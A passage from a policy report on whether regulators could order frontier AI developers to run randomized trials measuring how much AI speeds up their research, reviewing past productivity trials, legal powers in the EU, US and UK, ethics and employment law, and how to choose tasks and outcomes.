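The adoption-based estimate is much lower than the randomized estimate at two firms and much higher at the third, so no single correction would make them agree. The randomized estimates are too uncertain to show how large the true discrepancies are. But the adoption-based estimates have small standard errors, so they would look reliable to anyone who saw only them.

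The firms designed the experiments for business purposes, so nobody fixed the analysis in advance for publication. The economists filed their registry entry, *The Effects of Generative AI on High Skilled Work*, in October 2024, well after all three experiments had ended. When cleaning the Microsoft data, Cui and colleagues removed 208 people who were not software developers, 16 who had changed organisations and one who already had Copilot. These exclusions look reasonable, but a regulator would want the rules for them set before anyone saw the results.

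### Recruiting participants from outside

Anthropic has published a randomized trial of AI assistance, but it tested learning and did not use the company's own research tasks. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) randomly assigned 52 people to do two coding tasks with or without an AI assistant. Anthropic describes the participants as mostly junior software engineers recruited for the study. They all used Python regularly but did not know Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. They had up to 35 minutes for the tasks and then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

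The AI group took about 23 minutes and the comparison group about 25, a difference that chance could easily explain (*p* = 0.39). A rough 95% interval, calculated from the *p*-value, runs from 7 minutes faster with AI to 3 minutes slower. The AI group did clearly worse on the quiz, averaging 50% against 67%. The rough interval for that 17-point gap is 4 to 30 percentage points. A trial that measured only time would have missed this drawback, which could slow people down later if they need to find mistakes in the AI's code.

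Although the assistant could write a full solution on request, it saved little time, partly because some participants spent up to 11 minutes composing questions to it. The software engineer Goedecke, in *How does AI impact skill formation?*, points out that about half of the AI arm spent most of their time retyping the AI's code, and that without these people the AI users were 25% faster. But leaving them out undoes the randomization, because people who paste code may be quicker workers anyway, and nobody removed the equivalent people from the comparison arm. His stronger objection is that the assistant used OpenAI's GPT-4o, which was already old when the study came out and was weaker than Anthropic's own models.

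Anthropic has published a survey of 132 of its own engineers and researchers, but it did not randomize anything. *Randomized Controlled Trials for Conditional Access Optimization Agent* (2025) reports a trial of an AI agent for Microsoft's Entra admin center, a tool for managing who can access a company's systems. The participants were outside freelancers with experience of such work, who were paid more for being fast and accurate. Both arms could use any other AI tools, so the trial measured what the agent added to them. This made the comparison arm closer to current working conditions than one without any AI, but the result cannot show how much AI helps in total.

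The UK AI Security Institute, a government body best known for testing advanced AI models, has also run a trial. Its *AI and the future of work* reports on a pilot with 500 people from Prolific, a website that supplies research participants. The institute randomly gave some of them access to a language model released in early 2025. It set four tasks based on activities common to many jobs, such as monitoring a process, drafting technical specifications, planning work and interpreting information for others.

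On average, people with AI scored 25% higher but did not finish significantly faster. They also earned 61% more points per minute, a measure that treats 10 points in 5 minutes as equal to 20 points in 10. The results varied between tasks:

- **Monitoring and drafting.** AI raised quality by 22% and 23%, without a detectable effect on time.
- **Planning.** AI had no detectable effect on any measure.
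- **Interpreting information.** AI cut the time by 42%, a speedup factor of 1.7, but did not detectably improve quality.

The institute gives no confidence intervals and calls the results preliminary. An AI system marked the answers, and human markers agreed with it less closely on the planning task than on the others. Contamination is another concern, since people working at home can easily open a chatbot. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) warns that this is likely in online studies.

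The AI Security Institute could run the pilot without any employer's cooperation because the tasks needed no specialist knowledge. A trial on frontier AI research would need expert participants and access to confidential code and computing resources, which only the developers can provide.

### The closest trial to AI research

A search found no published randomized trials of AI assistance on AI research tasks at an AI developer. Chan and colleagues proposed such trials as a metric, but the related experiments they cited were in fields such as software development, consulting, customer support and professional writing.

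The nearest match is a study by mostly academic and independent researchers. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested how much AI helped people reproduce results from 20 published papers in machine learning and the social sciences. Reproducing a result means getting the original code running, often with missing files or outdated software, and checking whether it gives the published answer. People developing AI also do this when they build on earlier work.

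Five of the study's authors each attempted ten papers, five with AI and five without, in a random order. At least one person attempted each paper with AI and at least one without, so the trial compared different people on the same work. The AI was GPT-5.4 running in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. In the comparison arm, they could search the web but not use generative AI, including AI summaries of search results.

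Sessions without AI lasted 2.11 times as long as sessions with it. When adjusted for the sample of only five researchers, the published standard error implies a 95% interval of roughly 1.6 to 2.7. The true factor may well be higher, because the trial stopped every session after three hours, so a paper that would have taken six hours without AI counted as three. Five of the 25 sessions without AI reached this limit, and none of those with AI did.

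In 19 of the 25 AI sessions, the agent did all the work once the researcher had started it. The researcher could have done something else in the meantime, but a comparison of session lengths doesn't count that time as saved. But Nadgir and colleagues had no independently verified answers, so they could not tell whether AI made the reproductions more or less accurate. The participants had also helped design the study, although they never attempted a paper they had seen during the selection of papers. Reproducing a known result also leaves out most of the harder parts of research, such as deciding what to investigate.

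### What employers can randomize

The table compares the trials. Intervals for the three Copilot experiments, the Anthropic trial and the paper reproductions are calculated from published standard errors or *p*-values.

| Trial | Who or what was randomized | AI tested | Result with AI (95% interval) | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, 2024 | 96 engineers | Three code-editing features | 21% less time (40% less to 3% more) | Only one task; significance depended on the analysis |
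| Microsoft, 2022–2023 | 1,746 staff, individually or by team | Copilot | 27% more pull requests (2% to 53% more) | Low take-up; comparison arm wanted the tool |
| Accenture, 2023 | 320 developers | Copilot | 18% more pull requests (19% fewer to 55% more) | Few participants and a noisy outcome |
| Electronics manufacturer, 2023 | Teams, with 3,054 developers | Copilot | 54% more pull requests (30% fewer to 138% more) | At most six weeks between invitations |
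| Anthropic, published 2026 | 52 recruited engineers | Assistant using GPT-4o | 2 minutes faster (7 faster to 3 slower) | Many participants retyped the AI's code |
| UK AI Security Institute pilot | 500 online participants | Early-2025 language model | 25% higher quality (no interval given) | Possible use of AI in the comparison arm |
| Paper reproduction, 2026 | 50 sessions by five researchers | Codex with GPT-5.4 | Speedup factor of 2.11 (1.6 to 2.7) | Participants were authors; three-hour limit |

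Employers can randomize staff for a short task. In Google's trial, which took each engineer a few hours at most, 93 of the 96 engineers finished. It is the only one of the four employer trials in which the comparison group had to give up tools that everyone already had. But the engineers had volunteered, and they gave up some help with editing code. Asking researchers to work for weeks without agents that now do much of their coding would be a far greater imposition, and METR's follow-up suggests that many would resist.

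New tools are easier to randomize because nobody depends on them yet. But the Copilot experiments show that employers can have little time to run a trial, because staff who hear about a useful tool soon want it. AI developers could give each new internal model to a random half of their research teams a few weeks early. The other teams would keep using the previous model, so the trial would measure the gain from the upgrade, not the much larger gap between working with AI and working without it.

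## Finding the legal power to order a trial and securing staff consent

Some employers have randomized their staff's access to AI tools, but a regulator cannot order a company to do this unless a law gives it the power. Many laws grant an information power, which lets a regulator demand records and explanations. Some grant a testing power, which lets it examine the company's product. To mandate a trial, a regulator needs an experiment power, which lets it make a company assign its staff at random to different ways of working to produce data that doesn't yet exist.

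EU law lets regulators obtain information about AI models and test them, while US state laws give regulators narrower powers to obtain information. No AI law in the EU, California or New York clearly lets regulators order an experiment.

### What the EU can demand

The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, puts the European Commission in charge of overseeing general-purpose AI models, and the Commission's AI Office carries out most of that oversight. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains that the office could only engage with developers informally until August 2, 2026, but can now compel them.

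Article 91 lets the European Commission request the documents that the Act obliges a developer to keep, and "any additional information that is necessary" for checking compliance, according to the Commission's *Article 91* page. The Commission must state the legal basis and purpose of each request. The Act allows a fine of up to 3% of a developer's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for supplying incorrect, incomplete or misleading information.

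If a developer had already run a trial, the Commission could probably obtain the results this way. It could also ask for usage logs and task records. Telling the developer to do half of next month's research tasks without AI would be a different kind of demand, because the company would have to change how it works to produce the information. The Commission would also have to link the demand to compliance. The Act sets no limit on how much AI may speed up research, so the Commission would have to connect the speedup to an existing duty. The best candidate is Article 55, which requires developers of the most capable models to evaluate them and to assess and reduce systemic risks, such as large-scale threats to public safety.

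The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) makes that connection easier. Developers can follow this voluntary code to show that they meet Article 55, and it lists the ability to automate AI research among the possible sources of systemic risk. Signatories promise evaluations that are at least state of the art, and the code includes human uplift studies among its eight examples of suitable methods. These studies often test whether a model would help someone do harm, such as make a biological weapon, but the same design can test whether a model speeds up research.

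But a signatory can choose benchmarks or simulations from the same list. To insist on an uplift study, the AI Office would have to argue that the other methods are inadequate for this risk, which would be hard while no developer has published a randomized trial on its own research. The Code would be more useful once a company had agreed to run a study, because it suggests large enough samples and measurements of statistical power as ways to demonstrate rigour. Signatories must also describe how they have used a model, and expect to use it, in developing other models. Those descriptions could give the AI Office material for an Article 91 request, but they wouldn't show how fast the work would have gone without AI.

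According to the European Commission's *Article 92* page, the AI Office may evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks, or to assess compliance if the information it has gathered is insufficient. The Commission can appoint independent experts and request access to the model, including its source code. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), adopted in July, allows this access to extend to the model's weights, its hosting infrastructure, and every level of access that the developer's employees have.

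The AI Office could use this access to run its own randomized trial. It might hire forty machine-learning engineers, give half of them the model, and compare how long the two groups took on the same research tasks. Nobody at the developer would have to work differently. But the engineers would be outsiders doing set tasks, and they wouldn't know the company's code or its usual ways of working with AI as well as the staff do. METR's first trial suggests that knowing the code well can change how much AI helps. Although the July regulation can give evaluators the same access to the model as employees, it doesn't give them authority over the staff.

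Both powers may fail to cover the models that matter most. The Act's rules apply to models that a developer places on the EU market. Recital 97, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, indicates that a developer does not place its own model on the market merely by using it for internal processes, provided that the processes are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. A developer could argue that this covers a new model that only its researchers use, at least until it releases the model.

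The Commission might get further by negotiating. Under Article 93, a developer can offer commitments to reduce a systemic risk, and the Commission can make them binding. If the developer breaks them, the July regulation allows the Commission to reopen a closed case. A trial measures a risk but doesn't reduce it, so a promise to run one might not qualify by itself. The developer could instead promise to add safeguards if AI sped up its research by more than a stated factor, and to run regular trials to find out whether it had.

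### State laws and the FRONTIER Act

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks, report critical safety incidents, and send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties and takes effect on January 1, 2027. The Institute for Progress notes that neither law requires any disclosure specific to automated AI research. California may therefore learn that a company considers its internal use of a model risky without learning how much the model speeds up the company's researchers.

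Illinois also has a frontier safety law, SB 315. If Congress passed the FRONTIER Act as introduced, all three state laws would come under federal control, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026), which cites Representative Lori Trahan's office. Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced the bill on July 23, 2026.

According to BillTrack50's summary, the bill would subject very large frontier developers to ongoing assessments by licensed "independent verification organizations", which would check whether the companies' plans adequately reduced catastrophic risks. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reported in June that an earlier draft of the wider legislative package gave auditors full access to company records, personnel and systems. An auditor with this access could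 inspect a trial's records and interview the researchers in it, but could not assign their work.

The bill's emergency powers come closer to controlling how staff work. According to a July summary from Lori Trahan's office (2026), the Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a developer's internal use of a model after finding in writing that it presents an imminent catastrophic risk. Such an order could stop the company's researchers from using a model, but it would be hard to justify for only a random half of their tasks, because a model dangerous enough to meet the test would presumably be too dangerous to use on the other half.

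At last report, the bill was still in committee. Obernolte had hoped for a hearing in November. Trahan released an outline of a rewritten version on November 19, but the full text was not yet public ten days later, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). If the bill does not pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Democrats will then control both chambers (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026), while a Republican remains president. The law firm Crowell & Moring expects Democrats to press for rules on frontier models but considers the scope and timing of any law uncertain (*Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, 2026).

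The rewrite could also determine whether a state may order trials. According to Broadband Breakfast, the July version would bar states from adding "new substantive obligations" for AI developers on incident reporting, outside audits or openness about risks. A court might well count a mandated trial as such an obligation. Under the rewrite, state laws more protective than the federal one would remain in force, so California or New York could add its own power to order trials.

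### Why a general rulemaking power may not be enough

A US agency with broad authority to make rules might try to order a trial without waiting for a specific law. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) tried something similar with stock exchanges, several of which sued and won. Exchanges charge fees on some trades and pay rebates on others, and the SEC wanted to know whether these payments distort brokers' decisions about where to send customers' orders. In 2018 it adopted a pilot that would have lowered the maximum fee for 730 stocks, banned rebates for another 730, and kept the existing rules for a control group.

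In *New York Stock Exchange v. SEC* (2020), the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., threw out the pilot. The SEC had relied on its general authority to make rules necessary or appropriate to carry out the securities laws. The court held that that authority did not cover a one-off rule meant to find out whether there was a problem worth regulating. The pilot would have changed the exchanges' prices and imposed significant costs on them, even though the SEC had not yet decided that the existing fees needed to change.

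A regulator that ordered a productivity trial under a similar general power would be in much the same position. It would impose costs on a company to learn whether AI-driven research needs regulating. It also could not count on a court to defer to its reading of an unclear law, because the Supreme Court ended that form of deference in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024).

The ruling interprets the securities laws, and other appeals courts do not have to follow it, so it is narrower than a ban on ordered experiments. The court objected that Congress had not granted the authority, which Congress can do. A regulator relying on an AI law would be safest if the law named randomized trials and stated their purpose.

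Relaxing a rule also raises fewer objections than adding one. In an earlier experiment, begun in 2005, the SEC suspended a restriction on short selling for about a third of the stocks in a large index. An AI regulator currently has no equivalent rule to relax. If a future law limited the use of AI in research, the regulator could exempt randomly chosen projects and compare them with the rest. Companies would probably welcome the exemptions, but the regulator would have to accept more of the activity the law was meant to limit.

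### Experiments ordered under specific powers

Britain's energy regulator, Ofgem, has something close to an explicit power to order experiments. In 2016 the country's competition authority found that many households were paying too much because they rarely switched energy tariffs. It recommended that Ofgem test ways to prompt them to switch, using randomized trials where appropriate, and that suppliers be required to take part. Ofgem then added condition 32A to the standard gas and electricity supply licences, which lets it direct a supplier to test measures for engaging customers. It made the change under its statutory power to modify licences, and suppliers can appeal against such changes to the competition authority.

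In one of its trials, in 2018, Ofgem studied about 50,000 customers of a large supplier. It offered some of them a simple way to switch to a tariff negotiated for the whole group, and 22.4% of them switched, compared with 2.6% of the control group. Ofgem could not have obtained this causal estimate by asking suppliers for their existing records.

Condition 32A is a good model for drafting an AI regulator's power to order trials, but it depends on licensing. A company needs a licence to supply energy in Britain, and Ofgem can attach conditions to it. Frontier AI developers need no comparable licence to build models. The burden would also differ, because Ofgem's trials mostly required suppliers to contact customers and share data, while an AI trial would interrupt the company's most valuable work. Researchers would also find it harder to ignore an instruction to stop using AI than customers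 would to ignore a letter.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can impose much heavier burdens. Since 2007, section 505(o)(3) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act has allowed it to require studies or clinical trials after it approves a drug, to investigate a serious safety risk. The company usually has to organise and pay for the work. But the FDA can require a study only if reports of side effects and its monitoring of health data will not be enough, and it can require a clinical trial only if a less demanding study will not be enough.

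An AI law could include the same sequence. Before ordering a trial, the regulator would have to show that company records, staff surveys and its own tests of the model could not answer the question. METR's finding that developers misjudged even the direction of AI's effect would help it show this. The sequence would protect companies from trials ordered out of curiosity and give courts something definite to review.

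The FDA has had trouble getting required trials finished on time. Under a separate program, accelerated approval, companies can sell a drug based on early evidence but must then run trials to confirm that it works. In 2022, the inspector general of the US Department of Health and Human Services found 104 drug applications with incomplete confirmatory trials. For 35 of them, at least one trial was past its original planned completion date, and four were more than five years late.

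A delay of even one year could make an AI trial nearly useless, because the company would have replaced the model by the time the results arrived. In 2022, Congress allowed the FDA to require that a confirmatory trial be under way before it grants accelerated approval. An AI law could similarly require a developer to start a trial before giving most of its researchers a new internal model. But the FDA's strongest power is that it can block the sale of a new drug, and no regulator has that control over the internal use of AI models.

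Medicare, the US public health insurance program for older people, has randomly assigned hospitals to an experiment without their consent. Its joint-replacement model, which began in April 2016, gave hospitals a target price for each hip or knee replacement and the 90 days of care after the patient went home. Hospitals that stayed below the target could earn a bonus, and those that exceeded it could eventually owe money. Medicare chose 67 metropolitan areas by lottery, giving areas with historically high costs a greater chance of selection, and required almost all of the roughly 800 hospitals there to take part.

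Section 1115A of the Social Security Act gave Medicare the power to test new ways of paying for care. It does not expressly let Medicare force hospitals to participate, but Medicare argued that its authority was broad enough to do so. Congress had also barred courts from reviewing Medicare's choice of payment models and participants. The SEC's pilot had no such protection from court review.

Medicare's experience also shows how a mandate can reduce selection effects. In 2018, Medicare made participation voluntary in 33 of the 67 areas, and most hospitals that could leave did. Those that stayed were unlikely to be typical, so comparisons based on volunteers would have had the same kind of selection effect as METR's follow-up trial.

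The government could order the hospitals to take part in Medicare's experiment because it was paying them. It also buys from AI companies and could make trials a condition of its contracts, but a company that valued its privacy more than the sale could decline. A regulator could not copy Medicare's method of assigning whole organisations, because there are only a handful of frontier developers, compared with 67 areas in the experiment. It would have to randomize teams, people or tasks inside each company, which is more intrusive than changing what the company earns.

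### The case against a mandate

The closest published objection is in the Institute for Progress's August report, *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026). It advises against legally requiring companies to publish automation metrics, such as how often people review AI's work and how companies divide their computing power between tasks.

The advice covers publishing metrics, not running experiments, and does not directly address a trial whose results go confidentially to the government. It still counts against a mandate, because ordering a company to rearrange its research is more intrusive than ordering it to publish a number. Fist and colleagues also set five criteria for near-term policies, and it would be difficult for a mandated trial to meet at least three of them.

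One criterion is that a policy should impose little burden, or bring clear benefits, even if automated AI research proves less important than some people expect. A trial would take up researchers' time whatever it found. Another is that a policy should not put more cautious companies or countries at a disadvantage. A mandate would do so if foreign competitors were exempt, or if one company followed the rules properly while another complied only superficially. Fist and colleagues also warn against creating a regulatory apparatus likely to be misused. An agency that could decide which researchers may use which tools might come under pressure to use that power for other purposes, such as slowing down a company it disliked.

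Lawmakers could reduce each of these problems. They could limit the duty to the few largest developers, apply it to all of them at once, and cap the working hours a trial may affect. They could also make the power expire. Most of the frontier rules in the June draft of the federal package would have lapsed after three years unless Congress renewed them. A foreign company would still be hard to reach unless it sold its models in the country that imposed the mandate.

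The Institute for Progress also makes some of the best arguments for compulsion. It argues that the public interest in knowing about companies' automation activities outweighs commercial sensitivity, and that evaluating the risks properly "requires more than just open letters and private studies from AI companies". It also proposes redirecting resources away from automated research that crosses a risk threshold, which would require someone to measure that research reliably.

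The disagreement therefore depends largely on whether companies would produce good evidence voluntarily. So far, they have published no randomized trials on their own research. Outsiders would get much of the benefit of such a trial, and the company might discover something it would rather not publish, so companies have a weak incentive to run one without a mandate. But the lack of trials could also mean that companies consider them too disruptive or uninformative to be worth running, in which case a legal order would not make them more useful.

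The Institute for Progress recommends that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US Commerce Department's AI testing office, place staff inside frontier companies and sign contracts with them that support priority research. As a possible compromise, CAISI could use such a contract to pay a willing company for a pilot trial. This would give Congress some evidence about costs and practical problems before it decided whether to require companies to run trials.

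Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) offer a more general reply to the objection that a mandate is premature. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, they recommend policies that generate evidence for later decisions, because evidence on frontier AI is limited. A mandated trial would be one such policy, but they do not call for randomized trials. They observe that fields with stronger scientific foundations, such as medicine, have often prioritized them, and argue that AI policy should accept a broader range of evidence while the science of AI is immature.

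Companies would also worry about secrecy, because a list of current research tasks could reveal what a developer plans to build next, and the results could show competitors how good its unreleased models are. The EU's rules for model evaluations partly address this. Independent experts must keep business secrets confidential and follow security protocols, and the Commission must check their security arrangements before appointing them. In the US, the Supreme Court held in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) that the government may owe compensation if it discloses trade secrets that it had promised to protect. A law that kept task-level data confidential and published only overall results would be less exposed to such claims.

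### When ethics review applies

A legal order to the company leaves open whether its researchers must take part. The main US federal regulations on research with human participants, known as the Common Rule, cover research that federal agencies conduct or fund, and other research only if an agency has extended the rules to it. A developer that paid for a trial on its own staff would usually need no ethics approval under federal law. If CAISI funded or ran the trial, the rules would apply, because CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which has adopted them. A university that helped run the trial would probably also require its own review.

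Maryland applies the federal protections to all research on people in the state, whoever funds it. The consent law in California, where several frontier developers have their headquarters, covers only medical experiments.

The Common Rule defines research as a systematic investigation designed to contribute to generalizable knowledge. A company that compares two tools to decide which to buy can argue it is merely managing its business. That argument would be less convincing for a trial that a regulator ordered to inform policy for the whole industry.

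Where the Common Rule applies, an ethics board normally has to approve the study, and participants must be free to refuse or withdraw without penalty. The board can waive consent if the risk to participants is minimal, the study would be impracticable without a waiver, and several other conditions are met. A few weeks with less AI assistance might well count as minimal risk. But it would be hard to argue that requiring consent makes the study impracticable, since METR and Google both ran trials with volunteers.

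Without such rules, staff may get no choice. The comparison group in Microsoft's Copilot trial could not refuse, because nobody told them about the study. A regulator that ordered a similar trial would be responsible for the decision not to tell staff, even if the company had followed the law.

### Employment, privacy and works councils

Most US employers can tell their staff which software to use. Telling them to do some tasks without an AI assistant would generally count as an ordinary work instruction, although a unionised company might have to bargain over it. The measurement is more sensitive, since it involves timing individual researchers, recording their screens, and giving the data to a government or an outside evaluator.

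California's privacy law has covered employees' data since 2023. Large employers must tell staff what data they collect and why, and staff can ask to see it. The law does not generally require their consent, so it would affect a trial's paperwork more than its design.

EU data protection law is stricter. The European Data Protection Board, which issues guidance on the law, considers employees' consent unlikely to be valid in most cases, because they may fear the consequences of refusing. A company would therefore usually need another legal basis for using their data. It could claim a legitimate interest in running the trial, but staff would then have a right to object. If a law required the trial, the company could rely on that legal obligation, and the right to object would not apply. The law would still have to be proportionate, and requiring companies to record everyone's screen all day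 might fail that test if recording task times would be enough.

A company can have a lawful reason to use an employee's data without having asked whether the employee wants to be in an experiment.

Where employees have elected a works council, it may also have a say. In Germany, an employer needs the council's agreement before introducing technology that can monitor staff's behaviour or performance, which would almost certainly include software that records how long each researcher takes on each task. If the two sides cannot agree, a conciliation board decides. The council's right does not apply where a law already settles the matter, so a detailed mandate would leave less to negotiate than a general duty to run "a suitable trial". Consultation could still delay the trial by months. A company could avoid much of this by running the trial only in its US offices, but that would leave out some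 of its researchers.

### Compelling the company while staff can refuse

A law can require a company to run a trial without requiring anyone to take part. The FDA, for example, can order a drug company to run a clinical trial, but patients decide whether to enrol. A company that misses its deadlines can avoid penalties by showing good cause, which may include difficulty finding patients.

An AI law could follow this pattern by regulating the company's conduct. The company would have to invite every eligible researcher, assign tasks at random, protect anyone who refuses against retaliation, and report how many refused. Suppose a developer invites 200 researchers and 120 agree. It would have met its obligations if it invited them fairly, even though the 80 refusals could bias the result. It would have broken the law if it told managers to discourage people from joining. Managers should not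 learn who refused, so someone outside the chain of command would need to handle the invitations.

Some staff would probably join a trial willingly. Over 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter in July 2026 asking the US government to support tools for pacing automated AI development, according to Fist and colleagues. But signatories may use AI differently from other staff, and signing a letter takes less effort than working without one's usual tools for a month.

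A legislature could instead let the company make participation a job requirement. Reluctant researchers would then formally remain in the trial, but they could put off their no-AI tasks or secretly use AI. Those who objected strongly could resign, and experienced AI researchers have plenty of other job offers.

A better arrangement would ask for consent only to intrusive measures, such as screen recordings and interviews. The company would assign AI tools at random as an ordinary work instruction and, after telling staff about the trial, use the completion times its systems already record. Researchers who refused the intrusive measures would still count in the main comparison. This would be easiest to defend when the company was introducing a new model, because the comparison group would only be waiting for something they did not yet have. An ethics board might still insist that staff be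 able to leave the trial altogether, and in Germany the works council would have to agree to the use of the completion times unless the law had already settled the matter.

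## Choosing the tasks and the outcome

If a regulator orders a company only to "measure how much AI speeds up your research", the company can get almost any answer it likes by choosing the participants and tasks. New hires doing short coding exercises will give a different number from senior researchers running month-long projects. The order therefore needs to state the target quantity, the exact effect the trial should estimate.

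### Stating the target quantity

A usable measure might be the hours of attention that the company's research staff would need to finish the tasks open on March 1 without generative AI, divided by the hours they would need with the AI tools they had on that date. A task counts as finished when a reviewer who doesn't know whether AI helped accepts the result. This definition specifies the staff, the tasks, the AI tools, the comparison and the outcome.

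It also settles how to combine the tasks, which can greatly change the measured speedup. Suppose a team has 90 tasks that take one hour each and 10 that take 20 hours each. AI halves the time for the long tasks and doesn't change it for the short ones. Total time falls from 290 hours to 190, a speedup factor of 1.53. But a regression on the logarithm of task time, such as the one METR used, weights every task equally and gives a factor of only 1.07.

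Lijo (2026), an independent researcher, found a smaller gap of this kind in the data from METR's 2025 trial in the preprint *Counting the Bandages*. The 19% slowdown is the change on a typical task, while the same 246 tasks give a 24% increase in total hours. The second figure is larger mainly because times in the AI arm were more spread out. Both measures are legitimate, but a regulator should choose one before the trial. Total hours are the better choice because a company has a limited number of researcher hours and long tasks use most of them.

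A rule should not require developers to report what share of tasks AI sped up. Each task in these trials is done either with AI or without it, so nobody observes the speedup on any single task. Lijo calculates that METR's data are consistent with AI having helped on between 3% and 82% of the tasks.

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* advises researchers to define the target population separately from the sample they end up with. If a company wants to know about all 200 of its researchers but only 120 agree to take part, the target population is still all 200. The company should report how the 120 differ from the other 80, and shouldn't redefine the question afterwards to be only about volunteers.

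### Where the tasks come from

In METR's trials, participants submitted their own tasks. This method provides real work, done by people who know it, and the evaluator doesn't need access to internal systems. But the sample represents only the work that staff are willing to do without AI if the randomization requires it. Any researcher can distort the sample by holding a task back, as many did in METR's follow-up. Staff will probably hold back more as the tools improve, which would make results hard to compare from year to year. Results would be hard to compare between companies too if one company's staff depend more on AI than another's. METR's sample also leaned towards short tasks.

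Alternatively, an outside evaluator could draw tasks at random from the company's task tracker, the software in which teams list work to be done. No published trial of AI assistance appears to have done this, but the procedure would be simple:

1. The regulator picks a date, and the company freezes its list of open tasks on that day.
2. The evaluator draws tasks at random within each type of work.
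3. For each task, the team names the person who would normally do it, writes down what would count as finished, and forecasts the hours it would take without AI.
4. The evaluator then randomly assigns each task to the AI arm or the comparison arm.

Managers have to choose each task and who will do it before the task is randomly assigned to be done with or without AI. A manager who already knew that the next task had to be done without AI could choose an easy one or give it to the fastest person on the team.

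A random draw represents only the work the company records, and much of its work may go unrecorded. Becker and colleagues report that about half the tasks in METR's 2025 trial had no formal entry on the projects' own lists. An AI company's tracker may have similar gaps, since few people open a ticket before spending an afternoon on a strange result. Individual researchers have less influence over this sample than over one they submit themselves, but managers decide what to record and how finely to divide it into tasks. Results from one company should be fairly comparable from year to year if its recording habits stay the same. They will be harder to compare between companies, because one may write a ticket for every experiment and another for every project. Weighting tasks by their forecast hours removes part of this difference.

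Giving every company the same set of tasks makes their results easier to compare. *We need to get serious about uplift studies*, a post on the forum LessWrong, proposes preparing about 50 tasks every few months and timing engineers on them with different models. It estimates that this would cost roughly $10,000 for each new model, and perhaps ten times that if the participants were experts in a field such as AI research. Engineers would need different tasks in each round, because they would be faster at a task they had seen before.

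The people who write the library's tasks can influence the result through what they include. AI developers can influence it too, even without meaning to cheat. According to the LessWrong post, they already have strong reasons to train models on valuable, easily checked tasks, which are the kind that suit a library. Tasks also become outdated. For example, engineers used to spend a lot of time writing basic web page components by hand, until AI took over much of that work. If the regulator replaces every task, it can't compare results from different years, but if it keeps them all, the library gradually stops representing current work. Replacing a third of the tasks each year and keeping the rest secret would be a reasonable compromise.

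A library can include open-ended research problems. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Since May 2024, volunteers have cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two. METR estimated that each 1% improvement took about 16 hours of human work, though it considers this figure very uncertain. A trial could give researchers 16 hours, with or without AI, and measure how much they reduced the training time. Scoring would need no human judge. But the problem changes from year to year, because the easy improvements run out and later AI models may have been trained on the published solutions.

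A regulator should probably base its main estimate on tasks drawn at random from the tracker, and use a small shared library of tasks to compare companies. Tasks chosen by staff are useful for a pilot but too easy to distort to be used in a mandate.

### Which research work fits a trial

In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan and colleagues divide AI research into choosing ideas, designing experiments, running them and analysing the results. They include coding in experiment design, but coding has its own row here because it is much easier to test.

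| Kind of work | Possible trial task | Outcome | Fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideas and priorities | Choose between two ideas that colleagues have already tested in secret | Share of correct choices | Partial: tests judgment but not invention |
| Experiment design | Plan an experiment to answer a set question | Blind rating of the plan | Moderate |
| Code | Fix a bug or build a data pipeline | Hours until a blind reviewer accepts it | Good |
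| Running and watching training runs | Find the fault in the records of a past run | Hours to a correct diagnosis | Moderate for past runs, poor for large live ones |
| Analysis | Answer a set question from existing results | Hours, and errors found by an independent analyst | Good |

Idea work is hard to time because researchers can have a good idea away from work or spend a month on a bad one. Testing their choices about what to do next is more practical. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, Anthropic compared its AI model Claude with human researchers on such choices at difficult points in real research sessions. Claude matched the human's judgment 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. This tested the AI alone. To measure how much the AI helps researchers, the company would let a random half of them consult it before choosing,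 then compare both groups' choices with results that none of them had seen.

Large live training runs are the least suitable tasks for a trial. A company has few of them, and a missed fault could waste weeks of computing, so it would be unreasonable to take away useful tools. Past runs are safer to use, but participants then know there is a fault to find.

A trial limited to code and analysis can still be useful if the company reports that limit. To estimate the effect on all research work, the company would also need to know how staff divide their time. Chan and colleagues suggest automated time-tracking software for this, though it raises privacy concerns.

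### Long projects, waiting and tasks that only AI makes worthwhile

Projects lasting weeks or months may account for much of the important work in AI research. A trial could include them by splitting each project into short tasks and randomly assigning AI to some of them. But short tasks leave out the work of managing the whole project, such as realising in the third week that the original question was wrong. The tasks also affect one another. If a researcher uses AI to write code for one task, a colleague doing the next task without AI will still benefit from that code.

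Assigning AI to whole projects avoids this problem, but a company may start only a few dozen a year, and they differ a lot. The company could instead give teams two weeks on comparable projects, with or without AI, and ask reviewers who don't know which teams had AI to judge how far each got. This would cover only the start of a project, where AI may help more because there is less existing code to understand.

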